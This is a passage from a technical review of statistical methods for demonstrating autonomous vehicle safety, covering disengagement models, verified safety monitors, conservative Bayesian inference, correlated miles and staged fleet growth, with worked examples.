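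Counting the simulated crashes directly gave far worse predictions, ranging from zero to 47,304 crashes a year. One crash in five simulated hours scales up to 1,752 a year. Liu and colleagues think the simulator's training data included too few crashes to model how people cause them. They also simulated only human traffic, so the method still needs checking for AVs.

### Disengagements

Companies testing in California have to report disengagements, in which control passes from the automated system to the safety driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. They applied eight reliability growth models, which are statistical models of software that improves as engineers fix its faults. After each disengagement, the models predicted the distance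 the vehicles would drive before the next one, based on the distances between earlier disengagements.

The models gave different forecasts, and Zhao and colleagues could not tell in advance which to trust, so they compared each model's past forecasts with what had happened. If a model is well calibrated, the next disengagement comes sooner than its median forecast half the time, and sooner than its 10th percentile a tenth of the time. Most of the models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

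They then recalibrated the models, using each one's past errors to correct its next forecast. For example, if disengagements had come sooner than a model's predicted median 70 percent of the time, the correction would shorten that median. This removed most of the bias from most of the models and brought their forecasts closer together. The best estimate was a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

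Such a forecast helps a company judge whether it would learn enough from a test of a given length. If the disengagement rate stays constant, a median of 7,500 miles between disengagements means about nine in the next 100,000 miles.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless reject these models as proof of safety. A growth model extends the past trend, but the decision to remove the driver should depend on how the newest software behaves. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next disengagement. Even a model whose past forecasts were excellent cannot rule out such an update.

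*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that disengagement counts are a poor measure of danger. Safety drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they doubt the car can handle something new. At other times, neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. The count can also fall even if the dangers do not, because supervision can get worse as the software improves. A company that expects to be judged by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce them rather than the dangers.

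They do think growth models might help a company form a prior belief about the current software. The company would first have to remove the harmless takeovers from its log and add the dangers that everyone missed. It would also have to show that the model's very confident forecasts come true as often as they should, which takes a lot of data. Even with 528 disengagements, forecasts made with 99 percent confidence should fail only about five times.

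### Safety monitors

A safety monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. For example, it might use lidar to detect a fixed obstacle and brake if the car is approaching too fast. Such a monitor needs no machine learning, so engineers can specify what it must do and check the code against the specification. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2019 that monitors like this could justify more confidence before road testing than the learned driving software can.

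Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for vehicles in mines and factories, but less so for cars on public roads. Some dangers in traffic are too complex for a simple rule to detect or resolve. Manufacturers also have to get passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time, which limits how often a monitor can brake as a precaution.

Strigini pointed out that the benefit of even a fully verified monitor depends on which mistakes the main system makes. Suppose a monitor prevents 99 percent of the crashes that the main system would otherwise have with obstacles, but only half of those with crossing cyclists. If an update then removes most of the main system's mistakes with obstacles, the monitor will prevent a smaller share of the remaining crashes, because a larger proportion of them will involve cyclists.

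| Per million miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes with obstacles | 90 | 9 |
| Dangerous mistakes with cyclists | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes despite the monitor | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 94% | 73% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. If the company assumed that the monitor still prevented 94 percent of crashes, it would predict 1.1 crashes per million miles after the update, less than a quarter of the true rate.

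Multiplying the two systems' failure rates is also too optimistic. If the main system mishandles one situation in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000, multiplication gives one crash per million situations. But Bloomfield and colleagues report that in experiments with conventional software, adding a second, different program reduced failures by a factor of only 10 to 100 on average. The same reduction here would mean one crash per 10,000 to 100,000 situations.

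A company has to study the safety monitor in the vehicle it will guard and record whether each mistake is a false alarm or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. The monitor is right 99.99 percent of the time, but if only ten of the decisions called for braking, it missed a fifth of them. They show that when a log doesn't record the type of failure, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. Identifying false alarms also requires replaying some events, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

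### Turning the evidence into a prior

To combine this early evidence with a later driving record, an assessor has to express it as a probability. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a decision maker is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometer, or about 1.6 per 100 million miles. The bound comes from evidence such as verification of the monitors, tests of the learned components, simulation, track tests and the results of similar systems. The confidence is only 80 percent because of doubts about that evidence, such as whether the simulation is realistic.

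Bishop and colleagues do not derive the two numbers. For deaths, a company might argue for them with three claims:

- The main system makes a dangerous mistake at most once per 100,000 kilometers.
- The monitor fails to prevent a crash after at most 1 in 100 of these mistakes.
- At most 1 in 10 of the resulting crashes kills someone.

Multiplying the three limits gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ deaths per kilometer, assuming one death per fatal crash. If the assessor is 93 percent sure of each claim, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 21 percent, so the assessor can be at least 79 percent confident in the bound.

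The claim about the monitor is the easiest to challenge. Supporting it at 95 percent confidence would take about 300 dangerous mistakes without a crash, and at the claimed rate of mistakes, the cars would have to drive 30 million kilometers to make that many. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation and replay. An independent assessor could accept every test result and still put the confidence at 60 percent instead of 93, because the simulated mistakes might not resemble real ones.

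A regulator could ask how often such confidence has proved right before. Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2020 that assessors start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a method with ten successes out of ten, three successes out of three would justify 80 percent confidence. There are not yet three such AV systems, because showing a death rate below 10⁻⁸ per kilometer takes about 186 million miles without a death, and only Waymo has published a driverless record that long.

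Failures in other industries are also a reason for caution. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, even though both had gone through expensive development and verification. The company's engineers know the evidence for an AV best, but their employer benefits from a high number. Outsiders can challenge the 80 percent properly only if they can examine the logs and the simulator as well as the results.

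## Bayesian updating with only partly specified prior beliefs

A company that has judged how safe its cars probably are, and has then driven them without a mishap, can combine the judgment and the driving record by Bayesian updating. This usually requires a prior probability for every possible mishap rate. Few people can justify that much detail, and when the record is short, the unjustified details can determine the result.

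### Updating a complete prior

Statisticians often describe beliefs about a rate with a gamma distribution because it is easy to update. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each possible rate r a weight proportional to

r^(α−1) × e^(−βr)

If the mishap rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a mishap is e^(−rn), so updating on such a record multiplies the prior weight on each r by that factor. The result is another gamma distribution, with β + n in place of β. The prior therefore works like an imaginary record of α mishaps in β miles, to which the company adds its real miles. With no mishaps, the expected rate falls from α / β to α / (β + n).

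Suppose two assessors, A and B, both expect a new fleet to match the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A chooses α = 1 and B chooses α = 0.1. B's choice gives more weight to both nearly perfect cars and very dangerous ones. The fleet then drives 92 million miles without a death.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.1 |
| β | 92 million miles | 9.2 million miles |
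| Expected death rate before driving | same as human | same as human |
| Chance that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, before driving | 63% | 83% |
| Expected death rate after driving | 1/2 of human | 1/11 of human |
| Chance that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, after driving | 86% | 98% |

If the target is 95 percent confidence, B would approve the fleet and A would not. B would have been satisfied after 44 million miles, while A needs 183 million. Neither has made an obvious mistake. Even after a very long record without deaths, the death rate A expects is still about ten times the rate B expects, because the ratio of their α values never changes.

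Standard priors meant to express ignorance do not avoid this problem, because they lead to different results. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, which corresponds to α = 1 and a β of practically zero. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, corresponds to α = 1/2. Reaching 95 percent confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes about 275 million fatality-free miles with the uniform prior, as in the classical calculation, but only 176 million with the Jeffreys prior. Their predictions differ even more. After 1 million miles without a death, the chance of driving another 100 million without one is about 1 percent with the uniform prior and about 10 percent with the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior gives the same formula for this chance that Littlewood and Strigini used.

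Zhao and colleagues explain that the choice of prior may do no harm when there are enough data to outweigh it. With few or no deaths, however, the conclusion is very sensitive to assumptions that the assessor made only for convenience. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars have at most a hundredth of the human death rate, and fits a gamma distribution with α = 1 to that belief. The distribution falls so steeply that the chance of the cars being deadlier than human drivers is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ before they have driven a mile. The assessor had no opinion about how badly the cars might miss the goal, but the distribution implies that any miss would almost certainly be slight.

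Even the uniform prior can be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered safety software that acts only when called on. With a uniform prior, 4,602 correct actions in a row justify 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will also be correct. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to very low, low and higher failure rates, and looked for the worst prior that agreed with all three. The number of correct actions needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the line between low and higher rates.

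Strigini complains that the common advice to use standard mathematical functions requires engineers to "pretend they know more than they do". He and his colleagues propose that engineers specify only part of their prior beliefs.

### Finding the worst prior

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea behind conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). They argued that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgment will continue to matter. CBI uses only the parts of a prior that the expert can defend and draws the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

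In the version for autonomous vehicles, the assessor chooses a strict goal ε for the mishap rate and states the probability θ that the cars meet it. The company wants to show, with confidence c, that the rate is no higher than a less strict bound b, such as the human rate. Infinitely many priors agree with the assessor's one statement. After n miles without a mishap, the worst of them can be found as follows:

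1. The assessor has assigned a probability of θ to rates up to ε. The other 1 − θ could lie between ε and b or above b.
2. Rates between ε and b would satisfy the company's claim, so the worst prior gives them no probability and puts all of the 1 − θ above b.
3. Among rates above b, the lowest ones make a clean record most likely. The worst prior therefore puts the 1 − θ just above b, where the record does least to rule it out.
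4. Among rates up to ε, the highest makes a clean record least likely, so the worst prior puts all of θ at ε itself.

Only two possible rates remain. Updating them in the usual way gives

c = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

Dividing c by 1 − c turns this into a statement about odds:

c / (1 − c) = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((b − ε)n)

The driving record multiplies the prior odds by e^((b − ε)n). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the distance the company needs:

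n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (b − ε)

The company with 50 cars believed there was a 90 percent chance that its cars had half the human rate of serious or fatal crashes, and a 10 percent chance that they had three times the human rate. With this prior, it would need 1.4 million miles without such a crash, or less than seven months of driving, to be 95 percent confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. If it keeps the 90 percent but admits that it does not know how dangerous the cars would otherwise be, it needs 7.1 million such miles, or 2.7 years.

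Assuming that bad cars would be three times as dangerous as human drivers is less cautious than it looks. Cars that dangerous would probably have had a serious crash early on, so a clean record soon makes them unlikely. It takes far longer to rule out cars that are only slightly worse.

### The 69 million mile result

Zhao and colleagues published the best-known application of the method in 2019. They supposed that an assessor was 90 percent confident, before road testing, that an AV had at most a hundredth of the human death rate. They asked how far it would have to drive without a death to justify 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The values are θ = 0.9, c = 0.95, b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, so

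n = ln[(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9)] / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)

= 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation. However, unlike the classical confidence level, the 95 percent here is the probability that the cars are safe enough, given the prior.

The prior reduces the amount of driving needed. Prior confidence of 90 percent gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence from driving only has to slightly more than double the odds.

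| Prior confidence in the goal | Prior odds | Factor that driving must supply | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.8 | 144 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 93% | 13 to 1 | 1.4 | 33 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs almost as many miles as in the classical calculation. Raising the prior confidence from 50 to 90 percent reduces the required driving by 204 million miles, so in the published example the assessor's judgment replaces about three quarters of the driving. Lowering the prior confidence from 90 to 80 percent more than doubles the distance. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no driving, because the prior confidence already meets the target.

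The required distance also depends on the goal. If the assessor is 90 percent confident only that the cars have half the human death rate, instead of a hundredth, the distance rises to 137 million miles. A goal above the required bound gives no support. In the previous section, a decision maker was 80 percent confident in a limit of about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate is 1.09, so that belief could be true even if the cars were deadlier than human drivers. With only that belief, no amount of driving would justify a claim that the cars match human drivers. For the same reason, the method can never show that the cars are even safer than the goal.

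The company with 50 cars would need 27 years to drive even 69 million miles, though Waymo drives that far in about four months. The method is more practical for less demanding claims. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles on restricted industrial or agricultural sites, where the required bound might be one failure per 1,000 miles. With 90 percent prior confidence that the vehicles meet a goal ten times as strict, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 in the classical calculation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also describes the method as a way to reduce testing to a feasible level when confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high.

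### Five questions for an assessor

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to five questions that AV assessors are likely to face. The answers in the table all use 90 percent prior confidence in a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and a target of 95 percent confidence. For the third question, the table applies their formula to a fleet that has just driven 69 million clean miles.

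| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far must the cars drive without a death to support a claim? | 69 million miles, to match human drivers |
| How far must they drive if someone has died? | 3.9 billion miles with one death, to show a rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles |
| How much further must they drive to make up for a new death? | About 1.5 billion miles |
| How far must they drive in a new city, after 69 million clean miles in the old one? | Nothing if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous; 19 million miles if 99 percent sure; about 170 million if 80 percent sure |
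| How far must a new version of the software drive, after 69 million clean miles with the old one? | The same distances, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse |

The second and third answers are very conservative because the assessor has not specified how safe the cars are if they meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues assume a death rate no lower than one per 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for events such as a tire failure on a highway. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal are at this floor and would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is very strong evidence that the cars missed the goal. With a uniform prior, the claim in the second row would require 1.15 billion miles, less than a third as many.

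The answers about cities and software depend on how confident the assessor is in a comparison. If the assessor is 80 percent confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, the cars need about 170 million miles there, more than twice the 69 million they needed in the old city with no earlier record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct grounds for 90 percent confidence that the cars would meet the goal in the old city, but has only the weaker belief that the new city is probably no worse.

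A very long record in the old city can even make the new one harder to approve. The record makes it more likely that the cars were exceptionally safe there, and the small chance that the new city is worse then makes up more of the remaining possibilities. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. They suggest that assessors compare the results with and without the earlier record, rather than discarding it.

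### Correlated miles

All these calculations assume that the outcome of one mile does not affect the chance of a mishap in the next, which is not always true of real driving. A sudden change in conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and a fleet that stays on easy roads can go a long time without a mishap, even if it would do badly elsewhere.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a simple model that allows outcomes on successive miles to be correlated. The model has an overall mishap rate and a separate probability that a mishap on one mile is followed by another on the next. The miles are independent if the two are equal, but if the second is higher, mishaps cluster together, and so do mishap-free miles. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds the most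 pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

Let d be the assessor's prior probability of clustering. If d is no greater than 1 − θ, the worst prior gives all of it to cars that are slightly too dangerous and whose miles are perfectly correlated, meaning that every mile turns out like the first one. Such cars would almost certainly have a clean record however far they drove, so driving cannot rule them out. For rates as low as those of fatal crashes, the confidence after n clean miles is very nearly

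c = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − d)e^(−bn) + d)

In the 69 million mile example, a 1 percent chance of clustering, which would violate independence, raises the distance needed to 82 million miles. With a 5 percent chance, confidence never rises above 94.5 percent, so no clean record is long enough to reach the target.

Beyond a certain point, more clean miles reduce confidence. With a 1 percent chance of clustering, confidence peaks at about 98.8 percent after 620 million miles and then slowly declines. Even cars that meet the goal should eventually kill someone, so an extremely long clean record starts to look more like the result of easy roads or unnoticed failures. In the example, this decline matters little in practice, and the limit on how high confidence can rise matters much sooner. Confidence would not fall back below 95 percent until about 14 billion miles, which would take Waymo's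 fleet nearly 70 years to drive.

A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated. If enough failure-free driving follows, the worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the distance needed. Salako and Zhao also found that if an assessor considers clustering at least as likely as meeting the goal, no amount of failure-free driving after a few isolated failures raises the worst-case confidence above zero.

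They obtained a more encouraging result for a simple nuclear protection system that might have no faults. A perfect system would never fail, so a long record without failures cannot count against it, and confidence keeps rising toward a limit. AVs cannot benefit from this because they rely on machine learning to handle complex traffic, which nobody can expect to be free of faults.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence sometimes made little difference and was sometimes even the more cautious choice at first. But the effect can be enormous. In one example, software had passed 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming independence, an assessor could be 99 percent confident that its failure rate was at most 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gave clustering a 0.35 percent prior chance, they could claim only that the rate was at most one in ten. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically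 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also warned that the assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic.

Their model is itself a simplification because it considers only the correlation between one mile and the next, and assumes the type of correlation stays the same throughout. For example, it would not capture a fleet whose failures cluster only in winter.

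### Why intuitive caution can mislead

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor who saves work by finding it once and using it for every claim will get optimistic answers.

Suppose the fleet in the main example has driven 10 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants to know the highest expected death rate compatible with the 90 percent belief. The worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent probability on a death rate about 9.5 times the human rate. A rate this high raises the average considerably, but is not so high that the clean record rules it out. The worst-case expected rate is 37 percent of the human rate.

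If the assessor uses the same prior to calculate the probability that the cars match human drivers, the result is 96 percent, which meets the target. The correct prior for this calculation, which places the 10 percent probability just above the human rate, gives only 91 percent. The reverse mistake is just as serious. Using this second prior to calculate the expected death rate gives 10 percent of the human rate instead of 37 percent.

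Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's caution as relative, not absolute. The guarantee applies to a particular claim, a particular record, the stated beliefs and the chosen model of how mishaps occur. An assessor who changes any of these has to find the worst prior again.

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Is Problematic* (2026), Popov criticised conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) after comparing it with a more detailed Bayesian model that distinguishes between an AV's operating modes, and finding that CBI was not always the more cautious. Salako and Muhammad reply that the comparison was between different models, and that CBI would have been at least as cautious if it had also accounted for the modes. Their reply is mathematically sound, but it confirms that an assessor can apply CBI correctly and still be too optimistic if the model leaves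 out something important.

### Can anyone check the prior?

The main objection to CBI is that it replaces much of the road evidence with a prior that nobody can check. In the 69 million mile example, the assessor starts 90 percent confident that the cars have a hundredth of the human death rate. Showing that by driving alone, at the classical 90 percent confidence level, would take 21 billion fatality-free miles. The assessor is therefore using a belief that no company could test on the road to support a much weaker claim.

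The method's developers largely accept this. Strigini says that the very strong prior claims needed for extreme safety targets are "not commonly believable as of now". Zhao and colleagues write that more investigation is needed into how to support such beliefs, and they hope safety monitors will provide part of the answer.

Supporters of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reply that every Bayesian method needs a prior, and CBI requires the assessor to specify less of it. A gamma distribution includes the same kind of judgment about low rates, along with many others that the assessor may not have noticed. CBI reduces the judgment to a number that critics can see and dispute. Even if the result is disappointing, it shows the company which evidence is missing.

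Salako and Muhammad add that there are established ways to obtain such numbers from experts. An interviewer can describe different patterns of success and failure and ask how surprising each would be, given the evidence about the software. US nuclear risk assessments have used formal methods of this kind where there were too few data. These methods make a judgment more transparent and less prone to bias, but they do not uncover a single correct prior, as Salako and Muhammad acknowledge. They recommend repeating the calculation with each value if several are defensible.

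This is a better answer to the objection that the prior is hidden than to the objection that it might be wrong. Checking several values helps only if they all lead to the same decision, and in the 69 million mile example they do not. A fleet with 100 million clean miles would pass if the assessor started at 90 percent but fail at 80 percent.

Instead of accepting the company's prior, a regulator can use the formula in reverse to calculate how confident someone must have been beforehand for the driving record to be enough. If 50 cars complete their first six months without a death, that person must have been at least 94.9 percent confident that the cars had a hundredth of the human death rate. Without the six months of driving, the figure would have been 95 percent. Nearly all the support for a claim about deaths would still have to come from evidence the company had before the stage began.

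## How far past safe driving allows a fleet to grow

A company that wants to run 500 cars for the next six months needs to know how likely the cars are to get through that period without killing anyone, but it does not have to establish their true death rate first. Bishop and colleagues base their method for growing a fleet on this narrower question about the coming period. In the process, which they call confidence bootstrapping, safe driving at one scale justifies a limited increase in scale, the larger fleet produces more safe driving, and the company repeats the step.

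Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) applied an earlier version of the idea to airliners in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They wanted to explain how regulators can reasonably certify a type of aircraft after about 1,000 test flights when it may go on to make 100 million or more. They argued that the regulator initially needs enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then becomes evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. They had not tested this explanation, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

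### The chance of no mishap in the next stage

The assessor starts with a prior probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Only mishaps caused by the self-driving function count, not those caused by a snapped axle or a reckless driver in another car. A system without such a fault will never have a mishap of this kind, however far it drives. With probability 1 − P the system does have a fault, and the assessor makes no assumption about how bad it is.

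The fleet has now driven T miles without a mishap, and the next stage will cover rT miles. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first T miles. Its chance of getting through those and the next stage as well is x^(1+r), so the chance that the next stage passes without a mishap is

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The numerator is the probability of a clean record followed by a clean stage, and the denominator is the probability of a clean record. The assessor does not know x, so the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result.

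*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that the most pessimistic prediction comes from assuming that all faulty systems have the same mishap rate. If their rates varied, those that survived the first T miles would mostly be the safer ones, and the prediction would be more favourable.

The table shows the case where P = 0.9 and r = 5, so the next stage is five times as long as all the driving so far.

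| Chance that a faulty system would have a clean record (x) | Chance that the system is faulty, given the clean record | Chance that a faulty system has a mishap in the next stage | Chance of no mishap in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 5% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 9.1% | 41% | 96.3% |
| 0.69 | 7.1% | 84% | 94.0% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 99% | 95.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | almost 100% | 99.4% |

A system with a very slight fault is unlikely to fail in the next stage, and one with a severe fault would probably have failed already. The worst case is a fault of intermediate severity, near x = 0.69, where the chance of no mishap is about 94 percent.

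This figure depends more on the prior than on the clean record. Before any driving, the assessor could already claim at least a 90 percent chance of no mishap over any distance. The T clean miles raise this to 94 percent for the next 5T miles. For an assessor with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a one in six chance for the same record and distance.

The result depends on the ratio r, not on T itself. A thousand clean miles support the next 5,000 exactly as well as a million support the next 5 million, if the assessor has the same prior belief in both cases.

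Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a uniform prior for the faulty case is too optimistic here as well. With P = 0.5 and 1,000 clean trips, that prior gives a 99.95 percent chance that the next 1,000 trips will also be clean, whereas the worst case gives 83 percent.

### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future driving for which the probability of no mishap stays above a chosen level. For a given P and a given level, it is a fixed multiple k of the past driving, so its length is kT. Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P has to be for different horizons:

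| Horizon as a multiple of past driving (k) | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Finding the minimum of the earlier expression gives a formula for every entry. If c is the required chance of no mishap, the prior odds have to be

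P / (1 − P) = c / (1 − c) × k / (k + 1) × (c / (k + 1))^(1/k)

For c = 0.95 and k = 5, this is 19 × 0.833 × 0.692 = 10.95, or a prior probability of 92 percent.

An assessor can start with modest confidence in the system if the prediction covers only a little more driving. An assessor who thinks the system is as likely as not to be free of faults can predict a 95 percent chance of no mishap over further driving equal to a fifth of the safe record. If the further driving is 100 times as long as the record, the assessor has to be almost as confident before the recorded driving as after it.

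A fleet can grow quickly under this rule. Suppose the company with 50 cars has 92 percent prior confidence, requires a 95 percent chance of no mishap in each stage, and uses six-month stages. If each stage passes without a mishap, it can run 250 cars in the second stage, 1,500 in the third, and 9,000 in the fourth. By the end of the second year, the cars would have driven about 281 million miles, slightly more than the classical calculation requires for a claim about deaths.

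The prior makes this speed possible. The assessor had to be 92 percent sure at the outset that the software would never kill anyone, whereas human drivers would kill about three people over 281 million miles. Part of Koopman and Wagner's cyclic dependency therefore remains. The company no longer needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles before it can expand, but it needs a strong belief that it cannot get from driving.

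### From miles to months

Managers plan in months, but a growing fleet covers a given number of miles in less and less time. If the fleet stays the same size, the safe driving completed so far supports a further period k times as long. With k = 5, two months of safe driving support the next ten months.

Now let a factory add vehicles at a constant rate, each driving the same distance per month. After a time t, the size of the fleet is proportional to t and its total distance is proportional to t². The horizon ends after a further time h, when the total distance has grown to k + 1 times its present value:

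(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, h is 1.45t, so a safe year supports nearly another year and a half instead of five years. With k = 3, it supports exactly one more year. The production rate cancels out, so a factory that builds 1,000 vehicles a month has the same horizon in months as one that builds ten, as long as neither changes its rate.

With faster growth, a longer record no longer extends the horizon. If a fleet keeps doubling at regular intervals, its total distance eventually doubles at the same intervals, and the horizon settles at log₂(k + 1) doubling periods. For k = 5, that is about 2.6 periods. If a company doubled its fleet every six months, its horizon would stay at about 15 months, even after a decade without a mishap.

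A jump in production shortens the horizon immediately. After five years of steady production with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. Bishop and colleagues calculate that doubling output at that point cuts it to 5.8 years. Quadrupling output cuts it to 4.5 years, and the horizon takes about three more years of safe driving to recover. The vehicles are as safe as before, but the larger fleet will accumulate miles faster.

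The effect is largest when a company moves from a pilot to mass production. In another of the paper's examples, a company builds vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. It runs five of them for 24 months and then adds ten a month. The prior confidence is 92 percent and the target is 95 percent, so k = 5.

By month 24, the fleet of five vehicles has a clean record of 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to drive those 600 vehicle-months. If ten more vehicles arrive each month, the fleet has 15 vehicles in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, and it completes the 600 vehicle-months in ten months.

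The company can reduce the drop by phasing in production. If it adds three vehicles a month during the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, but the company has 84 fewer vehicles at the end of the first year. Whether the slower start is worthwhile depends on how quickly the company could react to bad news. A ten-month horizon may be ample for a company that can stop deliveries within weeks but too short for one with binding orders for the next two years.

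The constraint eases once the company retires vehicles as fast as it adds them, because the fleet stops growing and the horizon returns to k times the past driving. In the mine example, production ends after 16 years and each vehicle operates for 25. By roughly year 13, a clean record would support all of the fleet's remaining driving.

### One, three and nine cars on public roads

For public roads, Bishop and colleagues use the decision maker who was 80 percent confident in an accident rate below 10⁻⁸ per kilometer. This decision maker believes that the rate is very low, not that the cars have no faults, but the difference hardly matters over a short distance. If each test car drives 10,000 kilometers a month, a fleet with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ has about a 1 percent chance of an accident in its first 100 vehicle-months. The decision maker accepts a 10 percent chance, so the method can treat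 the 80 percent as P for those 100 vehicle-months.

An 80 percent prior and a 90 percent target give k = 3. The company can then expand as follows:

| Month | Cars | Clean record at the end of the month | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 vehicle-month | 3 vehicle-months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 vehicle-months | 12 vehicle-months |
| 3 | 9 | 13 vehicle-months | 39 vehicle-months |

The rule would have allowed 12 cars in the third month, so tripling the fleet is slightly cautious. If the company now stops at nine cars, it will use up the 39 vehicle-months in another 4.3 months. The total by then would be 52 vehicle-months, well within the 100 for which the approximation is good.

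The arithmetic is sound, but the 90 percent target is lenient at this scale. The accident rate in the example is close to the human death rate, so the accidents are fatal. Nine cars would drive about 240,000 miles in those 4.3 months. Human drivers have roughly a 0.3 percent chance of killing someone over that distance, and the rule would allow a chance nearly 40 times as high. To promise a stage as safe as human driving, the decision maker would have to start at least 99.4 percent sure that the cars had no deadly fault.

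The same target becomes strict as the fleet grows. Over the 13 million miles that 500 cars would drive in six months, human drivers have only an 87 percent chance of killing nobody. A regulator who adopted this method would do better to base each stage's target on the human figure for the same distance than to use one percentage for every stage.

### The total risk across all stages

A company might pass through ten stages, each with up to a 5 percent chance of a mishap. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one mishap could be as high as about 40 percent. With 92 percent prior confidence, it is at most 8 percent, even after a thousand stages.

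The reason is that a system without faults never has a mishap. If a faulty system has a mishap rate λ, the chance of driving M miles without one, as judged before the first stage, is

P + (1 − P)e^(−λM)

This never falls below P, so the total risk never exceeds 1 − P. The 5 percent figures do not sum to the total risk because each describes a different worst case, and no single system can be the worst case at every stage. A fault serious enough to threaten the first stage would almost certainly appear before the fifth, and one mild enough to stay hidden until the fifth is nearly harmless in the first.

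The bound holds only if the prior is right and the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same. It also covers only the first mishap. A faulty fleet that keeps driving will have a mishap sooner or later, however slowly it grows. Staging helps because the fleet may still be small when that happens.

Companies that release software updates gradually face a similar problem, and Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, solve it by sharing out a fixed total risk. In their scheme, some users get the update and the rest serve as a comparison group. The company sets a budget for losses and a probability δ of exceeding it that it can accept, and then gives each stage a tolerance Δ such that

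1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δₙ) ≤ δ

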